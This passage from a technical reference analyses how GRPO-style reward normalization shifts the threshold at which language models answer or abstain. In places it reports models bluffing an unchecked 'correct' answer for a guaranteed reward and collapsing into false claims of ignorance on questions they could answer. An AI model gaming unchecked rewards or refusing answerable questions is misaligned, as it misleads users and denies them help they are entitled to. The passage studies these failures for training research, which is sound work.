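Bottman and Oblomkov tested the predicted threshold directly, using groups of eight and subtracting the group's average reward without dividing. The model chose between a response with a certain reward and an attempt that is rewarded only if a checker accepts it. The prediction uses the payoff ratio, which is the average reward for an attempt divided by the certain reward, with q measured before training. The model should keep making attempts if the ratio is above 1 and stop if it is below 1.

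In one task, the model gets a short Python program and must judge whether it has a bug. If it reports a bug, it must also give an input that makes the program fail, which the checker can test. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward without any check. When the program has a bug, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed reward, while looking for the bug is risky. A second task works the same way, with logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules.

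The third task is abstention on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Adding λ to the usual rewards gives 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Centring removes the added λ, so nothing else changes. The payoff ratio is then q(1 + λ)/λ, which is above 1 exactly when q is above t\*.

They trained models on both sides of the predicted threshold in seven conditions. A run "survived" if the model still attempted at least 60% of held-out items at the end, and "collapsed" if it attempted at most 20%. The table gives the nearest ratio at which every run collapsed and the nearest at which every run survived.

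| Condition | q before training | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra practice | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Finding bugs, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Finding bugs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
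| Abstention, grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Four of the six complete brackets contain 1, and the other two lie slightly below it. These results are good support for a prediction with no fitted constants, but several brackets are wide, most endpoints come from only one run each, and the largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters. The two brackets for finding bugs are especially imprecise, partly because correct programs in the training mix can make attempts dip early even when the ratio is above 1.

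The three-level logic puzzles give a more direct comparison. With the same rewards, none of three runs survived when q started at 0.66, which put the ratio at 0.92. Extra practice raised q to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07, and all three runs survived. The practice may also have helped in other ways, but the result is what the formula predicts.

### When the model falsely claims ignorance

In the math task, the response with the certain reward is "I don't know", so a collapse doesn't mean that the model bluffs. It means that the model claims not to know things it does know. The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 70.1% of its attempts right on the training problems, so the predicted threshold is

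λ = q/(1 − q) = 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained it with four penalties. Before training it abstained on 2% of the held-out problems.

| Error penalty λ | Break-even t\* | Runs | Problems abstained on after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

With the highest penalty, the model even abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. For those problems q was probably above 0.9, so under Chow's rule, the model should have answered them. With the lower penalties, it made the opposite mistake of still answering most of the problems for which its chance of being right had been below t\*.

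This is consistent with the derivation, which describes how a group affects the answers to its own question. An update on one problem also changes how the model responds to others, and here the model mostly learned whether to answer math problems at all. It was slightly selective at a penalty of 2.9, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. Setting the right penalty is therefore not enough to teach a model which questions to decline.

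In training, q is the rate at which the grader accepts the model's attempts, which may be lower than the rate at which they are right. When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual grader, another language model, with fixed rules, their model abstained on the vast majority of questions, with 3.6% wrong answers and, judging by its score, almost no right ones. They think the rules missed partly correct and differently worded answers. If so, the rules may have pushed q below the break-even point for many questions that the model could answer.

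### How a run below the threshold can survive

The run with a penalty of 2.9 should have collapsed, because q started at 0.70, below the break-even point of 0.75. It didn't, because the model got better at math. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it attempted had passed 0.75, and from then on answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. Most of the rise in accuracy was probably real improvement rather than the model skipping hard problems, because accuracy rose by a similar amount with a penalty of 0.59, where the model hardly ever abstained.

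Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer, but it also raises q by rewarding right attempts over wrong ones. If q passes the break-even point while attempts are still common, attempts become more frequent again. If attempts die out first, the model has almost nothing left to learn from, and the collapse looks permanent. With the penalty of 9.4, accuracy on attempted problems rose to about 0.8, short of the 0.9 it needed, and attempts died out between steps 40 and 80.

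On the two-level logic puzzles, a small difference in the ratio could affect whether a run recovered. All four runs with a ratio of 0.95 recovered, although one first dropped to attempting only 6% of the relevant puzzles. Meanwhile, q rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. One of the two runs at 0.93 recovered, and none did at 0.80.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether improvement saved these runs by running a control with random rewards. Each attempt was rewarded with probability equal to the starting model's q, whether or not it was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not raise it by improving. They compared nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold. With the checker, five runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. With random rewards, all nine collapsed.

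So the reward for being right, not just the average reward for trying, rescued the runs. Above the threshold, the runs with random rewards also survived, as the formula predicts for a fixed q. The researchers didn't try random rewards on the math task, so the explanation there rests on the measured rise in accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary with a small network learning to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, crashing or running out of time earned 0, and retreating to an easily reached safe square earned a fixed amount in between, which is also the break-even point. With RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward without dividing the result, the network stopped retreating when a retreat earned 0.1. When a retreat earned 0.3 or more, the network soon retreated every time, although every maze had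 a route to the goal.

Arora and colleagues observed that RLOO could learn something useful if the safe reward was below the network's current success rate. A break-even point of 0.3 was too strict for a beginner, though it would be very lenient for a skilled navigator. An error penalty can also be too strict at the start of training. A designer may choose λ = 9 so that the finished model answers only when it is 90% sure, but if the starting model is right 70% of the time, centred rewards will at first teach it to stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with more generous rewards for attempts and cutting them later.

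## Check what dividing by the group's spread does

Dividing by the group's spread rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change their signs. But the factor differs between groups. With a penalty above 1, a wrong answer usually spreads the rewards out more than a right one does, so the division shrinks the losses from wrong answers more than the gains from right ones. Averaged over many groups, the advantages can then favor guessing on questions where the designer wanted the model to say "I don't know".

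### A group of two is a tournament

Suppose a group contains one attempt and one abstention. If the attempt is right, the rewards are 1 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the attempt gets an advantage of 1 and the abstention gets −1. If the attempt is wrong and λ = 3, the rewards are −3 and 0. Their average is −1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the attempt gets −1 and the abstention gets 1. If λ = 9 instead, the standard deviation is 4.5, but the advantages are still −1 and 1.

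The attempt's expected advantage is therefore

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1,

which is positive when q is above 0.5. Groups with two attempts don't change this, because whatever one attempt gains the other loses, and two abstentions get nothing. So the effective threshold is 0.5 for every penalty above zero. The smallest penalty moves the threshold from 0 to 0.5, and raising the penalty further does nothing.

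This is a two-player rank-order tournament in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, however large the margin. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about any group of two, where dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

The size of the penalty can also have no effect in larger groups. He and colleagues show that this happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the answers earned the higher reward, those answers get an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others get −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Neither formula contains the rewards, so a group of abstentions and wrong answers produces the same advantages whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100. The penalty's size affects the advantages only when a group includes a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

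### Four answers and a penalty of 3

With λ = 3, the designer wants the model to abstain unless q is above 0.75. On a question with q = 0.6, an attempt loses 0.6 points on average. Suppose one of the four answers to this question is an attempt and the other three are abstentions.

| The lone attempt | Probability | Advantage after centring | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.75 | 1.73 |
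| Wrong | 40% | −2.25 | −1.73 |
| Expected value | | −0.45 | 0.35 |

Centring alone correctly discourages the attempt, but dividing by the group's spread then encourages it. The attempt is the only answer with a nonzero reward, so its reward alone determines the spread. Tripling the size of that reward triples both the centred advantage and the spread, so the result stays at √3 or −√3 (about ±1.73).

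Now suppose that one answer is an abstention and the other three are independent attempts. Centring gives the abstention an expected advantage of 0.45. The division removes almost all of it:

| Right answers among the three attempts | Probability | Abstention's centred advantage | Standard deviation | Abstention's advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 2.25 | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 1.25 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
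| 2 | 43.2% | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 21.6% | −0.75 | 0.43 | −1.73 |
| Expected value | | 0.45 | | 0.00 |

The last case, where all three attempts are right, does the most to discourage abstaining. The rewards differ by only 1 point, so dividing by their small spread more than doubles the penalty for abstaining. When all three attempts are wrong, abstaining avoids a loss of 3 points, but the division gives this no more weight than missing a gain of 1.

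The same calculation gives the value of q at which each kind of group switches from favoring abstention to favoring attempts. With centring alone, this value is t\* in every row.

| Group of four | λ = 0.5 (t\* = 0.33) | λ = 1 (t\* = 0.5) | λ = 3 (t\* = 0.75) | λ = 9 (t\* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, 3 abstentions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 attempts, 2 abstentions | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
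| 3 attempts, 1 abstention | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Training uses a mixture of these groups, so the effective threshold lies between the smallest and largest values in each column. With λ = 3, it is between 0.50 and 0.60, however often the model attempts the question. With λ = 9, it is at most 0.65. Even an unlimited penalty could not raise it above about 0.67, so with groups of four, no choice of λ can teach a model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

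The first column shows the opposite error. A designer who sets λ = 0.5 wants an answer whenever q is above a third. At q = 0.4 an attempt earns 0.1 points on average, but every kind of group discourages it, so the model learns to abstain too often. Dividing by the group's spread moves the threshold towards 0.5, so the model guesses more if the penalty is above 1 and abstains more if it is below 1.

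Larger groups reduce the distortion but don't remove it. In groups of eight with λ = 3, the effective threshold lies between 0.50 and about 0.67. (These thresholds, like the two examples above, are elementary calculations, not published results. They assume that the attempts in a group succeed or fail independently, which is not true when the whole group shares a mistake.)

### When attempts are rare, every penalty acts like 1

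Che and colleagues worked out the general rule for a model that rarely attempts a question. Let h be the probability of an attempt. If h is far below 1/G, nearly every group has either no attempts or just one. A group of abstentions produces no update, because all its rewards are zero. A lone attempt gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The average push towards attempting is then roughly proportional to

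h(2q − 1)√(G − 1).

λ does not appear in the formula, so the designer's penalty has no effect. The push changes sign at q = 0.5, as it would with a penalty of 1.

When groups are large and the model attempts a question many times per group on average, different groups have similar spreads, so dividing by the spread is almost the same as dividing by a constant. This changes how fast the model learns but leaves the threshold near t\*.

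If q is between 0.5 and t\*, these two effects oppose each other. Training makes attempts less likely while they are common and more likely once they are rare, so the attempt rate settles in between, at a level that Che and colleagues prove is proportional to 1/G. With λ = 4.5, for example, the designer wants the model to abstain on every question with q below 0.82. If the model could learn each question separately, it would learn to abstain below 0.5 and always answer above 0.82. On the questions in between, it would answer a small fraction of the time, and that fraction would depend on the group size.

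How small that share is also depends on q, especially when the groups are small. For λ = 3, an exact calculation for this example gives:

| q | Group size | Attempt rate at which training settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 28% |

The designer wanted a rate of zero in all three cases. In groups of four, a question with q = 0.6 is so close to the highest possible threshold that the model ends up answering it nearly every time. So 1/G is a guide to how the rate changes with group size, not a prediction of 25% for groups of four.

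With division, a harsher penalty also does little to speed up learning. Che and colleagues calculated the push away from attempting for q = 0.3, groups of 256 and an attempt rate of 5%. Raising λ from 1 to 50 made the push about twice as strong with division and about 87 times as strong without it.

Discarding the groups that produce no update does not restore the penalty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent and describe how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with new samples until it has groups with mixed results. When only one answer in a thousand is an attempt, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and are therefore silent. But most of the groups DAPO keeps still have a single attempt, whose advantage doesn't depend on λ. Che and colleagues show that the filter leaves the expected push per sampled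 answer unchanged, so it can't correct the threshold.

### Tests on a trained gate

Che and colleagues first checked their formula by adding up every possible group outcome. When attempts were rare, the push divided by h matched (2q − 1)√(G − 1) to three decimal places for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the formula on real questions, whose values of q vary.

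For this, the researchers used short factual questions and Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained only a gate, a function with four adjustable numbers that determines whether the model answers or abstains. The gate's input was how strongly the model favored answering over abstaining on each question. The rewards came from answers they had sampled and graded beforehand. They tried groups of 64 and 256, penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and attempt rates from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

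The theory predicts that without dividing by the group's spread, doubling the attempt rate should double the push. With division, the push should also double while attempts are rare, but above an attempt rate of about 1/G it should grow only with the square root of the rate. In the table, a slope of 1 means the push grows in proportion to the attempt rate, and a slope of 0.5 means it grows with the square root.

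| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with division, above the changeover | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| Slope with centring only | 1 | 0.951 |
| Factor by which the changeover moves from groups of 256 to groups of 64 | about 4 | 3.79 |
| Location of the changeover, relative to an exact calculation | 1 | 0.989 |

Below the changeover, the push did not depend on the penalty at any attempt rate tested. This is the central claim, and it held on real questions that differed in q.

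The tests so far have measured the push on a small gate, but they haven't shown a full model settling at the predicted attempt rate. When the researchers trained whole models, they used RLOO, which does not divide by the spread. Those runs concern a different problem, a collapse into refusing everything, which depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The theory also leaves out some features of real training, such as the limits on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

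### What division would do to a measured threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained with centring alone. In an appendix, they used the model's actual success rates on their two-level logic puzzles to calculate where the threshold would have been if they had also divided by the group's spread.

They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 training puzzles, checked every attempt, and used the results to compute the expected push for groups of eight. The puzzles offered a guaranteed reward b for the unchecked answer and a reward r for a valid attempt. With centring, the push changed sign at a payoff ratio, qr/b, between 0.97 and 1, depending on how often the model gave the unchecked answer. With division, it changed sign at 0.77 for every rate of unchecked answers they tried.

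At a ratio of 0.77, r equals b. If r is only slightly larger than b, the rewards in a group whose attempts all succeed are nearly identical, and dividing by their tiny spread turns the small difference into a large push towards attempting. On these puzzles, such groups were common enough to outweigh the groups in which attempts failed. The group of four with three right answers and one abstention shows the same effect, because it has the smallest spread and the strongest push against abstaining.

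The result looks even worse when expressed as an error penalty, where b is λ and r is 1 + λ, so r is larger than b however high the penalty is. If abstention had been the safe choice on these puzzles and the success rates had been the same, no penalty would have been high enough to make training favor abstention overall. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't train any models with division, so their lower threshold is still a prediction.

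They also point out that the threshold with division depends on how q varies between questions, not only on its average, so two training sets on which a model has the same overall accuracy can have different thresholds. With centring, only the average matters if the model attempts every question equally often. A designer who keeps the division would therefore need success rates for individual questions to calculate the threshold.

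### Models that ignore the target

The closest evidence from trained language models comes from a method by Wu and colleagues that kept the division and taught models almost the same behavior for every target accuracy. Wu and colleagues blamed this failure, which He and colleagues later set out to fix, on the difficulty of learning from many targets at once. Other researchers suggested that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all.

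He and colleagues found that groups with a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention were rare and became rarer during training. Most groups had only one or two different rewards, so dividing by the group's spread removed the effect of the penalty's size from nearly all the updates. A model can hardly learn to treat a target of 0.9 differently from one of 0.1 if the advantages are the same for both.

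Their own method worked without the division, so the failure can't be explained by a single model being unable to follow many targets. But division was probably not the whole problem. By the calculation above, dividing in groups of four would still leave some difference between the targets. The effective threshold would be between 0.35 and 0.50 for a target of 0.1, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for a target of 0.9. The models behaved almost identically at every target, which suggests that something else also contributed, perhaps the noise that Wu and colleagues described.

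### When division does little harm

A penalty of 1 is the exception because it puts right and wrong answers equally far from an abstention. Swapping them therefore reverses every advantage in the group without changing the spread. At q = 0.5 the two cases cancel, so the threshold stays at 0.5 for every group size and attempt rate. Che and colleagues make this point for rare attempts and use it to help explain why Wei and colleagues could reduce errors with standard GRPO and a penalty of 1 without causing runaway refusal.

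That success therefore doesn't show that division is safe with other penalties. The rise in abstention between Wei and colleagues' runs with break-even points of 0.25 and 0.75 doesn't show it either. In groups of four, division would have moved the lower break-even point to between 0.40 and 0.50 and the higher one to between 0.50 and 0.60. Abstention would still rise with the break-even point, but by less than the designer intended.

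Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found that the choice of normalization made little difference to accuracy. Hou trained a model with 1 billion parameters on grade-school math for 80 steps, using groups of eight and a right-or-wrong reward. The study compared four variants of GRPO that differed in how they adjusted for length and in whether and how they centred and divided the rewards. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and changing the random seed changed a variant's accuracy by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread, got 52.9% and 54.4%, slightly ahead of the standard method's 52.6%.

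This doesn't contradict the results on abstention, because Hou's models had no option to abstain. With only two possible rewards, there is no break-even point for the division to move, so it only changes how much weight each question gets, giving more to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The study suggests that a developer can drop the division without losing accuracy, though two short runs of a small model are weak evidence.

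Hou also identified a benefit of dividing. When the grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the two models improved 91% and 106% as much as they had with an accurate grader. On average, such errors shrink the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers and shift both by the same amount. Hou argues that centring removes the shift and division restores the difference, leaving only some extra noise.

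That argument fails once the model can abstain, because the grader's errors affect attempts but not abstentions. If the grader reverses 10% of verdicts, it accepts an attempt with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. With λ = 3, this probability must exceed 0.75 for an attempt to have a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the break-even point rises to q = 0.81 even before dividing by the group's spread.

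## Check for errors that the whole group shares

The thresholds given so far for division by the group's spread assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but all the attempts come from one model answering one question. If the model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, it may well give the same wrong date in all four attempts.

Economists call luck that affects every contestant a common shock. It cancels out when rewards compare sampled answers with each other, as it does in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. This helps when the shared luck is unrelated to whether the model should answer, but the comparison also cancels out mistakes that every sample repeats, which training should correct.

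### When shared luck should cancel

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, asked when an employer should pay by rank. In their model, each worker's output is the sum of two parts:

output = own part + common shock.

Part of each worker's output depends on their own effort and luck, and the rest is a shock that is the same for everyone. The workers might be salespeople with similar territories, whose sales all depend on regional conditions that the head office can't observe. The employer sees only the outputs and cares only about average profit. The workers dislike risk, so to keep them the employer has to pay more on average when pay is uncertain.

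Without a common shock, the best individual contract, which pays each worker for their own output, beats the best tournament because the other workers' outputs carry no information about that worker's effort, so ranking only adds noise. Green and Stokey prove that the individual contract is better by replacing any tournament with a contract that pays each worker the average prize their output would have won. Workers have the same reason to make an effort but face less risk, so the employer can pay them less.

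If the common shock is large enough, the tournament works better than individual contracts. A worker's own output then reveals so little about effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage. The tournament works as well as before, because a shock that hits everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. With enough workers, an employer who uses a tournament does almost as well as one who could observe the shock directly.

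Green and Stokey also mention a 1982 result by Holmström that is closer to GRPO. He showed that the group's average output can contain all the available information about the shock. The employer can then base each worker's pay on their own output and that average, just as centring uses each answer's own reward and the group's average reward.

Suppose a harsh grader takes half a point off every response in the birthday example, including the abstentions. The rewards fall from 1, −3, 0 and 0 to 0.5, −3.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average also falls by half a point, so the centred rewards are still 1.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the general formula. After centring, the error left in each response's reward is its own grading error minus the group's average error, so any error that the whole group shares cancels out.

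A hard question works the same way if every response is an attempt. It lowers all their expected rewards equally, and centring removes this shared drop, so training doesn't discourage a response just because its question was hard. An abstention earns 0 regardless of difficulty, so when a group includes one, a harder question lowers the attempts' expected rewards relative to the abstention's. The model needs this difference to learn when to abstain.

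### When every sample makes the same mistake

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about obscure birthdays that all look alike to it. It always gives the same date for a given person, and 60 of the 100 dates are right, so the chance that a sample is right is either 0 or 1 for any one question. But the model can't tell which 60 are right, so the relevant q for Chow's rule is 0.6. With a penalty of 3, it should abstain on all 100.

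Sampling one question repeatedly can't reveal this 60%, because it shows how consistently the model answers, not how often its consistent answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether consistency matches accuracy. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Then they checked whether, for example, answers with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time.

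Agreement between samples generally matched accuracy in base models, which have only learned to predict text, when they answered without reasoning first. Reinforcement learning for following instructions systematically broke this match, and so did step-by-step reasoning. Developers often use GRPO on models that have had this training, reason step by step, or both, so agreement between samples may be a poor guide to accuracy in those models.

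In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's default answer were all wrong and had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A method that detects errors by looking for disagreement among samples did about as well as chance on the self-consistent ones. The researchers used a setting that makes samples more alike than usual, so such errors may be rarer in training.

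Most of these errors seem specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Training can also make a model's samples more alike. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and their colleagues, reported that the responses in some groups became nearly identical early in a GRPO run.

If all four responses give the same wrong date and λ = 3, every reward is −3 and so is the average. Every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about its error from that group. Raising the penalty makes no difference. A single abstention restores the signal:

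| Group of four, λ = 3 | Attempt, centred | Abstention, centred | Attempt, divided | Abstention, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.75 | 2.25 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 right | 0 | – | 0 | – |

But abstentions may be rare. If a model abstains in 2% of its responses, about 15% of groups of eight responses contain at least one abstention. If it abstains in 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do.

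### Division sets the threshold at one half

With centring alone, an abstention in the table gains 2.25 when the attempts are wrong and loses 0.75 when they are right. The gain and loss balance on average at q = 0.75, as the designer intended. After division, both are 1.73, so they balance at q = 0.5.

This holds for any group whose attempts are either all right or all wrong. Let q be the share of look-alike questions on which the attempts are right, and let the group have k attempts and G − k abstentions, with at least one of each. As before, the average reward of an attempt is m = q − λ(1 − q).

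| | Attempts right | Attempts wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt's centred reward | (G − k)/G | −λ(G − k)/G | (G − k)m/G |
| Group's spread | √(k(G − k))/G | λ√(k(G − k))/G | |
| Attempt's advantage after division | √((G − k)/k) | −√((G − k)/k) | (2q − 1)√((G − k)/k) |

The expected centred reward is the same as for independent attempts, so centring alone leaves the threshold at t\*. Division then cancels λ, as it does in any group with only two different rewards. This makes the effective threshold 0.5 for any penalty above zero, any group size and any mix of attempts and abstentions.

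This elementary derivation was made for this reference and is not a published result, though parts of it have appeared elsewhere. The spread for right answers matches the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and setting k = 1 gives the case with only one attempt, which Che and colleagues analyzed. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that can make extra calls to inspect an image, with a penalty for each call. If all the responses in a group are correct and differ only in how many unverified calls they made, dividing by the spread cancels the size of the penalty.

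Larger groups don't help when every attempt shares the same error, though they can when attempts are independent. The threshold is 0.5 even in a group of a thousand, because repeating a mistake adds no information.

Shared errors can also remove the limit that independent errors place on guessing. With q = 0.6, λ = 3 and independent attempts in groups of eight, training settles at an attempt rate of 28%. If the attempts in each group are instead always right or wrong together, training on average favors attempts at every attempt rate, so a model that can't tell the questions apart learns to answer all of them.

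Most real errors probably fall between these extremes. With three attempts, one abstention and λ = 3, the threshold is 0.60 if the attempts are independent and 0.50 if they always share an outcome. It is about 0.55 if they share an outcome in half of the groups and are independent in the rest.

### How often groups agree

If each attempt is right with probability q, the probability that all G attempts in a group are wrong is (1 − q)^G. Hou used this kind of calculation to estimate that at 18.3% accuracy, 80% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. That estimate assumes all the questions are equally hard.

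Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, proved that differences in difficulty between questions can only raise the share of unanimous groups, meaning those whose answers are all right or all wrong. They logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5 9B on grade-school math. In 54.75% of them every answer was wrong, and in 14.5% every answer was right. If every question had been equally hard for the starting model, which got about a quarter right, only 32% of the groups would have been unanimous.

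Three other 2026 papers report similar rates: *EP-GRPO*, *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues) and *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu).

| Measurement | Task | Group size | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Grade-school math | 4 | 69% |
| Yu | Grade-school math | 5 | 50–75% |
| *EP-GRPO* | Competition math | 8 | 59% |
| Ellison and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | Math | 8 | 54% |
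| The same, 4 billion parameters | Math | 8 | 47% |
| The same, 1.7 billion parameters | Logic puzzles | 8 | 63% |
| The same, 4 billion parameters | Logic puzzles | 8 | 57% |

These figures include both groups whose answers were all right and groups whose answers were all wrong. Only Nie and colleagues' log separates the two, and it covers a single run. In the *EP-GRPO* run, the share of unanimous groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, which could mean the model was answering more problems correctly on every attempt. These measurements also come from training that rewarded right answers and had no separate reward for abstaining, so they can't show how often an abstention would have broken the agreement.

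When every answer in a group is wrong, the answers may still differ from each other, as four wrong answers to a math problem might. This makes no difference to whether the model learns to abstain, because wrong answers all get the same reward whether or not they repeat one mistake.

Larger groups can reduce the problem when answers vary. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, training with groups of four raised the model's score from 25.5% to only 28.4%, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. But for some questions, the answers are all right or all wrong at any practical group size. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 190 competition problems on which a small math model was always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty for drifting from the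 starting model dominated the updates.

### Discarding groups with identical rewards

Many developers discard unanimous groups and sample replacements, which *DAPO* calls dynamic sampling. Without it, fewer groups contribute to each update as a model improves, because the model gets every answer right on more questions, and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling to the paper's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

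Che and colleagues' proof that this doesn't change the expected push per sampled answer is short. Groups with identical rewards contribute nothing, so

average push per group = share of mixed groups × average push per mixed group.

If 40% of groups are mixed, discarding the rest makes the average push per remaining group 2.5 times as strong. But the developer must sample an average of 2.5 groups to get one mixed group, so the average push per sampled group doesn't change. The effective threshold stays at t\* under centring, or at 0.5 under division with shared errors.

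The filter weakens the pull back towards the starting model, because the penalty that creates this pull applies once per update and the filter leaves fewer updates for the same number of samples. In Che and colleagues' example, with groups of eight and one attempt per thousand responses, the pull per sample is 125 times weaker.

The proof concerns the average push for a given amount of sampling and leaves out noise, so it doesn't contradict the improvement in *DAPO*. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that the training steps reported for dynamic sampling count updates, and that there are usually several times as many sampling steps. At a success rate of 10%, a model needs about 10 samples on average to produce both a right and a wrong answer. Ellison and colleagues found only a small benefit in their smaller model, whose math accuracy rose from 37.7% to 38.5%.

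Che and colleagues' result covers only filters that discard groups with no push. The filter in *DAPO* counts right answers and discards a group if none or all of its answers are right. This is harmless with a right-or-wrong reward, but not once the model can abstain:

| Group | What it teaches | Filter on identical rewards | Filter on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Nothing | Discard | Discard |
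| Wrong answers and abstentions | Abstain | Keep | Discard |
| Right answers and abstentions | Answer | Keep | Keep |
| All right | Nothing | Discard | Discard |

If attempts always share an outcome, every group that survives the second filter encourages answering. The effective threshold then falls to zero whatever the penalty, even without division. Independent attempts suffer less if there are several in the group. With groups of four, centring alone and λ = 3, the filter lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.74 for three attempts and 0.67 for two, but to zero for a lone attempt. (These are elementary calculations, not published results.)

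Filtering groups by reward can backfire when the reward includes terms besides correctness. Yu subtracted up to 0.3 points for long answers, so the shortest answer in an all-wrong group scored best. Such groups passed a filter on the reward because their scores differed, and dividing by the spread turned those small differences into full-size advantages. A model that started at about 71.5% on grade-school math fell to 4.0%, with answers only a few tokens long. With a filter on correctness instead, it reached 75.4%. When Yu dropped the division, the model didn't collapse under either filter, though these were single runs.

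Yu recommends filtering on the outcome of the task rather than on a reward with extra terms. For a model that can abstain, the possible outcomes have to be right, wrong and abstained. A filter that discards a group only when all its responses have the same outcome would then remove Yu's all-wrong groups but keep the groups that teach the model to say "I don't know".

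## Check the mix of easy and hard questions

Training compares answers to one question at a time, but each update can also change how the model answers other questions. Learning to say "I don't know" to hard questions can therefore make a model say it to easy ones too. How often it does so depends largely on the mix of easy and hard questions in the training set.

### One question at a time

An abstention earns 0, so it scores above average whenever the group's average reward is negative. That happens when

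λ × number of wrong answers > number of right answers.

If a question is so hard that a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score higher under any penalty above zero. If it is so easy that the group contains only right answers and abstentions, the abstentions score lower, however large the penalty. With no penalty, the left side is always zero, so no group favors abstaining.

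For one abstention in a group with seven independent attempts, the average centred advantage is:

| q | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.79 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | −0.83 | −0.79 | −0.70 |

With λ = 3, the hard question encourages abstaining 3.5 times as strongly as the easy one discourages it.

To find out which groups drive abstention in practice, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They set aside groups that can't affect abstention because all the responses were of the same kind or none was an abstention. Among the rest, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated.

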